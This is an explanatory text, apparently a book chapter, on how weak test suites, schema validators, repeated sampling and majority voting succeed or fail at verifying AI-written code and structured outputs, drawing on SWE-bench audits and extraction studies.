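Another Django task shows how a weak test lets a wrong patch through. The issue asked the developers to make Django pass a database password to a separate program through an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. Environment variables must be text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The project's own test used only the password "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed. These patches fail when the password is a number, such as 123456.

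SWE-ABS is a system for finding and closing such gaps. It has two stages, and a language model (GPT-5 by default) writes the tests in both.

1. The model writes new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, then loosens any that depend on incidental details such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests leave some of these lines unused, the model writes more tests to run them.
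2. The model writes altered versions of the gold patch, each meant to contain a subtle mistake but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgments decides whether an altered version really behaves differently. If a faulty version passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If an equivalent version fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

One altered version handled a file format in which "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, marks a missing value. The altered code recognised only "NO" and "no". It passed the existing tests, which used only those two spellings, but would fail on "No".

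The second stage matters because a test can run a line of code without checking what it does. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. In SWE-ABS, the model's initial tests caught at least one faulty patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unused lines raised this only to 198, while adding the deliberate mistakes raised it to 251.

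Yu and colleagues applied the stronger tests to patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. An agent here is a model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 failed the new ones, or about one in five. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, and its share of tasks solved dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

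They also read 100 of the rejected patches. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. In one task, a "Save as new" button should have appeared for anyone with permission to add records, but an agent's patch also required permission to change existing ones. Only seven patches had type errors like the one with the password, so a type checker would probably have caught few of these mistakes.

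### Why the audits disagree on the number of wrong patches

UTBoost, an earlier system whose first author also led the work on SWE-ABS, found far fewer wrongly accepted patches. Its published total is 345, with 169 in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection. That total covers weaker agents from late 2024 and includes errors in reading the test log. The two systems can be compared more fairly on the 11,041 patches above, of which UTBoost's tests rejected 105.

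The two systems differ mainly in how they look for gaps. SWE-ABS first creates mistakes that the existing tests miss, then writes tests to catch them. UTBoost asks a model for tests related to the issue, without targeting a particular mistake, and examines a task more closely only when an agent's patch and the gold patch give different results. UTBoost also used GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.

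*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) helped separate these explanations. Its system, PROBE, also creates faulty versions of the gold patch, but it is stricter about which tests it keeps. A test must pass on the gold patch, fail on at least one faulty version, and still pass when a program rewrites the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables. A model then screens out tests that still seem tied to one implementation. Li and colleagues ran PROBE and UTBoost with the same model, GPT-5-mini.

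The table shows the TRAE agent's results on all of these tests. The last column gives the share of the agent's wrong patches that the original tests accepted, which is f in the acceptance formula. The calculation assumes that each stronger suite is right about every patch and that every patch the original tests rejected was wrong.

| Tests | Tasks solved | Implied f of the original tests |
|---|---|---|
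| Original | 78.8% | |
| With UTBoost, as Yu and colleagues compared it | 77.8% | 5% |
| With UTBoost, using GPT-5-mini | 75.6% | 13% |
| With PROBE | 72.4% | 23% |
| With SWE-ABS | 62.2% | 44% |

UTBoost found more wrong patches with the newer model, but PROBE, using the same model, found about twice as many as UTBoost for this agent. The number found therefore seems to depend on both the model and the method. Across ten leading agents, PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129, with only 14 in common. This small overlap suggests that each method misses many wrong patches.

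It is harder to say how much of the remaining difference between PROBE and SWE-ABS consists of real errors. Li and colleagues read 66 of the patches that PROBE rejected and found one rejection ambiguous and the rest correct, so the true figure is probably not much below PROBE's, which is the lower of the two. SWE-ABS may find more errors because it uses a stronger model and keeps more of its tests, but some of the extra tests may also reject correct patches.

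### Correct patches that fail

A test written with one fix in mind can check details specific to that fix. In a task from pytest, a tool for running Python tests, the program crashed when it tried to display certain values. The gold patch displays them safely and also cuts them off at 42 characters. The issue did not ask for that limit, and the display function used in the fix allows 240 characters normally. One test that SWE-ABS generated failed any output longer than 42 characters, so it would have rejected other correct fixes.

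Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this kind of problem in 53. They revised or removed the faulty tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Leaving out those 53 tasks instead would have lowered the count to 1,683. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-reject rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A faulty test might reject most of the correct patches for its task or none of them.

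Even in the password example, it is debatable whether the 25 patches are wrong. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, asks for a change in how Django passes the password and does not mention numeric passwords. The gold patch handles them, so the developers may well have wanted this, but someone who had read only the issue could reasonably assume that passwords are text.

Wu and colleagues report on PatchDiff, an earlier study of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. On automatically generated inputs, 260 of them behaved differently from the gold patch. The researchers read 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the gold patch therefore justifies a closer look at a patch, but not automatic rejection.

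The developers' own tests can be unfair in the same way. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flawed tests or descriptions that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. For one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails.
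- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task in the algebra library SymPy came from a pull request, or proposed set of changes, that resolved three issues. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks, so a programmer working only from the issue descriptions would struggle to score above about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

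Models can pass unfair tests if they have seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter named "edit_only", which is not in the description. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model that remembers the original solution can therefore pass an overly strict test that a programmer who solves the problem independently might fail.

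OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

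By then the best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, at most 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests that were too lenient, which was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. For other broken tasks, models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

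### What maintainers would accept

In software projects, a change also has to do more than pass the tests. A maintainer, who looks after a project's code, reads a proposed change before merging it into the main version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in their normal work. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

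Maintainers differ in taste and can make mistakes, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

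The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches did not properly fix the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. If the specification is that the program should behave correctly, only the first two kinds are false accepts. A badly written patch can pass even a perfect test suite, because tests check what the program does, not how easy the code is to maintain. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

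METR cautions that this result does not establish a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The study covers 95 tasks from one benchmark, and its newest model dates from September 2025. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

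Human reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, but, like test suites, they are not exact oracles. As the 68% baseline shows, the maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

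METR's maintainers also read 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the automatic tests. They found a valid patch for only one task. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audits, which checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether they had rejected one in practice, so a task with an unfair test adds nothing to its count if the patches that failed the test were wrong anyway. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could also be as high as 19%.

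### Why more attempts do not make up for weak tests

An agent can retry when a patch fails the tests, and computation is cheap enough to allow many attempts. Stroebl and colleagues studied this approach in 2024 with models that are now old, but the limit they described applies to any model because it is the precision ceiling that follows from the acceptance formula.

Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p = 0.10, and the tests accept every correct attempt and a fraction f = 0.05 of the wrong ones. One attempt then has three possible outcomes.

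- It is correct and passes, with probability 0.10.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045.
- It fails, with probability 0.855, and the system tries again.

The system reaches attempt number k only if all the earlier ones have failed, which has probability 0.855^(k − 1). With up to N attempts, the chance that it submits a correct answer is therefore

0.10 × (1 + 0.855 + 0.855² + … + 0.855^(N − 1)) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.855^N) / 0.145.

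The chance that it submits a wrong answer is the same expression with 0.045 in place of 0.10.

| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 29.7% | 4.4% |
| No limit | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0% |

In every row, 69% of the submitted answers are correct, because 0.10 / 0.145 = 0.69. A stronger model that solves the same problem 75% of the time on its first attempt will therefore be more accurate than the weaker one, however many attempts the weaker one makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that, for this reason, several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

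In practice the proportion gets worse with each attempt, because problems differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of problem, using values based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the HumanEval benchmark. In their example, 58% of problems are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

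The chance that a problem is hard rises from 42% at first to 83% after one failed attempt and 97% after two, because easy problems seldom produce a failure. With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third. Developers therefore have reason to trust a late pass less than an early one, and to have the system report how many attempts it made.

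Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules about naming, line length and comments. Programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger suite also broke these rules more often than correct programs did.

### What better tests cost

A better test suite raises the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve. In the example with p = 0.10, reducing f from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the share of correct answers among those accepted from 69% to 92%. Reducing f to 0.005 raises it to 96%.

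But added tests can reject correct patches as well as wrong ones. Suppose that stricter tests reduce f from 0.05 to 0.04 but also reject a fifth of the correct patches. The share of accepted patches that are correct stays at 69%, and the system needs more attempts to find a correct one. If the stricter tests reduce f to 0.01 while rejecting as many correct patches, the share rises to 90%, which may well be worth the extra attempts. Anyone who strengthens a test suite therefore needs to measure both effects, using wrong patches and correct patches that differ from the gold patch.

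The computation is fairly cheap. SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task, or $1,250 for all 500. UTBoost cost $1.60 per task, but it improved the tests for so few tasks that Yu and colleagues put its cost at $80 per improved task, compared with $5 for SWE-ABS. These figures leave out the human work, which is probably the larger expense. Yu and colleagues had to inspect the new tests for all 500 tasks. OpenAI's first audit had six engineers review each of 138 tasks, for a total of more than 800 reviews.

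Larger test suites also take longer to run. Wu and colleagues describe experiments on small programs in which larger suites reduced the number of wrong repairs but could also reduce the number of correct ones found within a fixed time, because the repair system spent more of that time on testing and less on looking for other repairs.

The main obstacle to using UTBoost, PROBE and SWE-ABS outside benchmarks is that they all need a gold patch, either to work out the correct result or to confirm that a new test accepts a correct repair. A bug that nobody has fixed yet has no gold patch. A model can write tests from the bug report alone, but it may misread the report the same way when writing both the tests and the patch. For the Django task, somebody would first have to decide whether a password can be a number.

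## Schema validators for structured data and tool calls

Developers can use a schema to specify the form that data must take, such as whether a password can be a number. A program called a validator then checks data against the schema. The usual standard for language models is JSON Schema, which describes data in JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. Models write JSON when they copy the details of an invoice into a database, and when they make tool calls, which are requests for other software to run a function with given arguments. A validator can check a schema's rules exactly, but those rules cover little of what makes a value correct.

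### What a schema can state

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested tool calls that add a meeting to a calendar. Their schema contains most of the common kinds of rule.

- The call must have a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic, and no other arguments.
- The duration must be a whole number and at least 1.
- The date must consist of four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens.
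- The function's name must be "create_calendar_event", the only allowed value.

These rules would accept the date 2026-99-99, though a stricter pattern could exclude it. A more basic limit is that a validator checks only the call, not whether it matches the user's request. If the user asks for a 30-minute meeting and the call gives 180 minutes, the call is still valid. A maximum of 120 minutes would block this mistake, but it would also block every real three-hour meeting. JSON Schema also has no arithmetic, so developers have to write separate code for rules such as requiring one field to equal the sum of others.

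### An invoice with two errors

Suppose a model extracts the following values from an invoice, and the supplier meant 3 April by 03/04.

| Field | Printed on the invoice | Extracted | Schema rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 450.00 | 450.00 | Number, at least 0 |
| Three chairs | 360.00 | 360.00 | Number, at least 0 |
| Delivery | 40.00 | 40.00 | Number, at least 0 |
| Total | 850.00 | 8500.00 | Number, at least 0 |
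| Invoice date | 03/04/2026 | 2026-03-04 | Date |
| Due date | 05/05/2026 | 2026-05-05 | Date |

Every value passes its own validation rule, but the total is ten times too large and the invoice date is wrongly given as 4 March. A rule that the line items must add up to the total catches the first error, because the items add up to only 850. The rule does not show which number is wrong, so a person or another program still has to check the page.

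The date is harder to check. *MADP* (2026), which describes a system for processing invoices, lists a rule that the invoice date must come before the due date. Both possible readings of the date, 4 March and 3 April, satisfy this rule. Nothing else on this invoice shows whether the supplier writes the day or the month first, so resolving the ambiguity requires an outside record, such as the purchase order or another invoice from the same supplier dated 25/03. When such checks pass, the system in *MADP* raises its confidence in the fields to near certainty. That is reasonable for amounts that have to add up, but not for a date that only has to be earlier than another.

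Rules that compare fields also produce false accepts and false rejects. To allow for rounding, *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) accepts sums that are off by up to 0.5%, which on this invoice would let through an error of 4.25. It also skips a rule if any of its fields is missing, so an invoice can pass with some rules untested. A sum check also passes if the model makes every amount ten times too large.

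Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, found that such rules added little on three sets of invoices and order forms, because most of the wrong values were well formed. In one case the model gave the sender's name as the customer's, and in another it gave the print time as the issue date. *VERDICT* (2026) reports that confidence scores were less reliable for fields that shared a type with another field in the schema, such as two dates or several names, because a plausible value could belong to another field.

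### Validating afterwards and constraining the output

A validator normally checks an output after the model has finished it. If the output fails, the application can ask the model again or stop. Constrained decoding instead prevents invalid output while the model is writing. A model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. At every step, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

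In the calendar call, suppose the model is about to write the duration and assigns a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would begin text, 0.3 to the number 30 and 0.1 to the number 180. The schema allows only a number, so the program removes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4. This raises the probability of 30, the right answer, from 0.3 to 0.75 and the probability of 180, a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 0.25.

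Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that constraining a model's output to a schema never makes the correct answer less likely if the model's reasoning before the answer is the same with and without the constraint, and the correct answer is valid under the schema. The second condition fails if, for example, a schema requires a due date and the invoice has none. The model then has to invent one, so developers should allow an empty value for any field that a document may lack.

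Constrained decoding also removes the information a validator would have given. If every output is valid, the validator accepts every answer, right or wrong. In the acceptance formula, a and f are then both 1, so passing the check doesn't change the probability that an answer is correct.

### Valid but wrong answers from small models

Ray compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema through constrained decoding. The test used three very small models meant for phones and other cheap hardware (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B), which have 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 short problems, such as counting balls in a box, joining the last letters of words, and tracking who holds a key after two swaps.

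| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in valid output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

An application that discards invalid outputs would therefore have received about as many right answers with the prompt alone as with enforcement. With the prompt alone, 38.5% of outputs were visibly broken, and enforcement replaced nearly all of these with wrong answers that looked usable. Even without enforcement, validity did not indicate correctness, since the figures imply that a validator would have passed 61% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones.

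The arithmetic problems suggest why accuracy fell. With the prompt alone, the models got 32.2% of them right, but only 3.3% were both right and valid. So most right answers came in outputs that broke the format, probably because the models wrote out their working. With the schema enforced, there was room only for the answer, and accuracy dropped to 5.3%. SmolLM2 did better with the schema, so the loss is not universal even among models of this size.

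The calendar calls show the difference between validity and correctness more clearly. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid calls for all 200 requests with or without schema enforcement, but the share with the right arguments fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration, including the 30-minute meeting that became 180 minutes.

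Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the expected function with the expected arguments. The models tested were larger, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but still small by 2026 standards.

| Model | Valid without schema | Correct without schema | Correct with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
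| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

The schema added nothing where the calls were already valid. For Qwen3-8B, it made another 15.5% of the calls valid but only another 5.5% correct, and that 5.5% were probably already right in substance. Verma also gave the models requests that none of the available functions could handle. Mistral-7B correctly made no call in only 46% of these cases, compared with 91.5% for Qwen3-8B. A validator would pass the unwanted calls if their arguments had the right form.

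Larger models also return valid data with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions from documents and transcripts in a given schema. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values and 46.9% of its complete answers matched the reference. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American". Most models also ran with reasoning switched off, so for both reasons these figures overstate the number of serious errors.

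### Where constraints rescue an answer

Some malformed outputs contain the right value. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. In a task involving a receipt, two of the models wrote prices as text ("4.98" instead of 4.98) where the schema required numbers. With constrained decoding, their score on that task went from 0 to 100%. Across the tasks with known answers, Llama-3.2-1B's score rose from 77.1% to 98.6%.

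The schema constraint could not supply a missing step. One task required two calls, one to search the web and another to send an email, but Qwen3-0.6B only ever made the first. Its output was still valid because the schema allowed a list with a single call. Requiring two calls would have forced the model to write a second one, but would not have ensured that the call was useful. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks, though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

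A schema helps more when it includes information about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave models four names and asked for the last letter of each, so the answer had to be exactly four letters. They let each model reason freely, then extracted the answer from the same reasoning with and without the four-letter rule. The rule raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 62.9% to 68.7%.

### Reasoning before the constrained part

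Researchers disagree on how much of the loss comes from enforcing a format and how much from asking for it. On school mathematics problems, Verma found that asking for JSON changed accuracy by less than six points in either direction, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found a larger average loss from asking for a format (3.9 points) than from enforcing it (1.6 points). Nguyen and colleagues found no loss from enforcement when they kept the prompt and format the same and added rules about valid answers.

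The effect varies with the model, and the proof by Nguyen and colleagues does not cover cases where the constraint also changes the reasoning. Size alone does not explain the differences. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% when its output was constrained. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average from using JSON, whether or not the format was enforced. Developers therefore need to compare constrained and unconstrained output on the model and schema they intend to use.

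There is more agreement on the remedy, which is to let the model work out the answer before the constraint applies. One way is to put a text field for reasoning before the answer field, since the model writes the fields in order. Another is to ask for a free answer first, then use a second call to put it into the schema. Lee and colleagues found that using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. A third way is to switch on the constraint partway through a single output, once the model has finished reasoning. This added fewer than 15 tokens in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

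In a smaller test by Ray on four small models, reasoning first and formatting the answer afterwards produced 40.7% correct answers, all in valid output, compared with 26.8% for a schema with room only for the answer. Reasoning first recovers accuracy lost to the format, but a model that misreads an invoice will still put the wrong value into a valid field.

### Voting field by field

Repeated extraction might expose such values. Voting on each field works better than voting on whole records, because long records seldom match completely. If a record has 20 fields and each independently takes its usual value in 95% of samples, only about 36% of samples have the usual value in all 20.

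*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents, used a field-by-field vote among up to five systems to help prepare its reference answers. A program first standardizes dates, capitalization and spacing, and matches table rows by an identifying field instead of by position. A missing value counts as a vote for "absent". If most systems leave a field empty but a minority find a value, the field goes to review, because the majority may have overlooked it. The same steps suit repeated samples from one model. Because the vote can combine a net amount from one sample with a tax amount from another, any rules that compare fields should run after it.

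Few studies have measured whether agreement on a field's value shows that the value is correct. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), a study of self-consistency, lists structured output among the tasks it did not test. The two most direct tests both used invoices, and neither found agreement very useful.

Jin and colleagues at the bank OCBC had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read each document five times. They measured how often a right value had higher agreement across the five readings than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1, and agreement scored between 0.54 and 0.73. The bank wanted to approve fields without human review while keeping errors among them to 10% or less, but using agreement alone, it could approve at most 0.4% of fields. The models often returned the same wrong value all five times, and no threshold on agreement can remove those errors.

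*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar result with GPT-4o, an older model. Agreement among five samples scored 0.744 on the same scale, compared with 0.705 for the model's token probabilities from a single call, and was hardly better for choosing which fields to send to a person. Using two different prompts worked better than repeating the same one. One prompt asked for each field by name, which tends to produce invented values for absent fields. The other asked the model to scan the document and list the fields it found, which tends to miss inconspicuous ones. A classifier trained on the agreement between the two outputs scored 0.828.

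Evidence from outside the samples helps more. Jin and colleagues combined several signals, including a second model's reading, the position of the value on the page and a separate text-recognition program, and could then approve 49% to 72% of fields within the same error limit. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, took a similar approach with Claude Sonnet 5 on 800 shop receipts. Automatic grading marked only 49.0% of the extracted fields correct. A score combining three-sample agreement with other signals, including whether the value appears in the source text, accepted 31.8% of fields with an error rate of 9.6%. The true error rate was probably lower, since a human audit found that the automatic grading tended to mark correct values wrong.

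Agreement between different models can be more informative than agreement between repeated samples from one model. In *Beyond human gold standards*, several models extracted sample sizes and drug classifications from medical abstracts. Accuracy approached 100% as the required level of agreement rose, but fewer abstracts met the requirement. Disagreement is often uninformative in free-text fields. *From API to Action* reports that four models gave identical descriptions of the brain area treated in only 48.6% of clinical trials, mostly because they worded the same information differently.

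None of this evidence covers the date on the example invoice. Jin and colleagues compared the numbers in dates but ignored their order, so their scoring would have counted 4 March as a correct reading of 3 April.

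## Majority voting on maths and science questions

Repeated readings of an invoice seldom exposed a wrong value, because the models tended to make the same error each time. Researchers developed majority voting for a different kind of task, where a model reasons to a short answer, such as a number or the letter of an option. There, a mistake in the reasoning may lead to a different answer each time. Voting helps a great deal on some of these questions and does harm on others, depending on a simple condition.

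### The results of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on language models with 20 to 540 billion parameters. The table compares the majority answer from 40 samples with the answer from a single chain of reasoning, in which the model always chose the most probable next token. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

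| Model | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, vote of 40 | ARC-Challenge, single answer | ARC-Challenge, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 42.9% | 49.5% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 55.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 85.2% | 88.7% |

Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain.

One of the word problems shows why agreement between different solutions might indicate a correct answer. Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? PaLM's single answer was 40, because it subtracted the first 20 miles but left out the last 15. One sampled solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Correct solutions can use different steps but must all reach 25,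 whereas mistakes can lead to many different numbers. The argument is weaker if one mistake is especially likely, since every sample that leaves out the last 15 miles will give 40.

Majority voting gains more from sampling different chains of reasoning than from reordering the examples in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues put the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt into 40 different orders and took one answer from each, the majority answer was right on 19.2% of GSM8K questions, compared with 27.7% when they sampled 40 chains of reasoning.

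### When a vote helps

As a model is sampled more times on the same question, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. A large enough vote is therefore almost always right if the correct answer is the most probable one, even if the model gives it less than half the time, and almost always wrong if a wrong answer is more probable.

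The table shows this for two questions, each with three possible answers. Ties are broken at random, and the figures for 100 and 1,000 samples are approximate.

| Number of samples | Correct 40%, wrong 35% and 25% | Correct 35%, wrong 45% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 44% | 34% |
| 100 | 71% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 97% | under 0.1% |

The model is only slightly better on the first question than on the second, but a majority vote over 1,000 samples almost always gets the first right and the second wrong. With five samples, voting barely changes the accuracy on either question.

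The number of samples a majority vote needs depends on how much more probable the correct answer is than any other. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that, for a question with M possible answers, if the correct answer's probability exceeds that of every other answer by at least θ, a vote of n samples is wrong with probability at most (M − 1)e^(−nθ²/2). Halving θ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same bound.

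The correct answer can win a vote by a large margin with only a small share of the samples, provided the wrong samples are spread across many different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that voting can succeed even when the model is right only 30% of the time. For example, if seven wrong answers each have a probability of 10%, a vote of 100 samples picks the correct answer more than 99% of the time.

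The effect on a whole benchmark is the sum of these gains and losses. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, voting over a very large number of samples raises accuracy on that question by 1 − p when the correct answer is the most probable one and lowers it by p when it is not. Voting therefore helps most on a benchmark with many questions where the correct answer is the most probable but the model still often makes mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern with small open models. Voting raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on harder problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition.

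### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how majority voting works on questions with two possible answers. If voters decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 64.8% of the time, and one among 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

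Voting can take many samples to become reliable, even when each answer is right more than half the time. Aksu considers answers that are right 55% of the time, for which voting takes about 1,400 samples to reach 99.9% reliability. Five checks that each accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones reach the same level, and finding an answer that passes all five takes only a few dozen calls. This assumes that the checks make errors independently, which is hard to arrange in practice.

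Voters may also share errors. Let r be the correlation between two voters' correctness, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The vote share of n such voters then varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. This is the effective sample size. With r = 0.1, it is 5.3 for ten voters, 8.2 for 40 and 9.9 for 1,000, and it never reaches 10.

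The effective sample size does not determine how accurate a large vote can be. Repeated samples from one model share only the question, and are independent once it is fixed. Some questions are easy for every sample, and others mislead most of them. Aksu proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is right less than half the time, so adding votes cannot reduce the error below that share.

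Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on four fifths of a set of two-option questions and with probability 0.2 on the rest. A single sample is right 76% of the time, and a majority vote over many samples is right 80% of the time, because it fails on the remaining fifth. Now suppose the probability is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.62 on the other half. A single sample is again right 76% of the time, but a large vote gets every question right because most samples are right on each one, even though the effective sample size is never more than about 9.

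### Where extra samples stop helping

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 samples included a correct answer for 82.9% of the problems, and 10,000 samples did so for 98.4%. They also tried to select the correct answers by majority vote, by the scores of a second model trained to rate answers, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the method that improved most went from selecting a correct answer for 40.5% of the problems to 41.4%.

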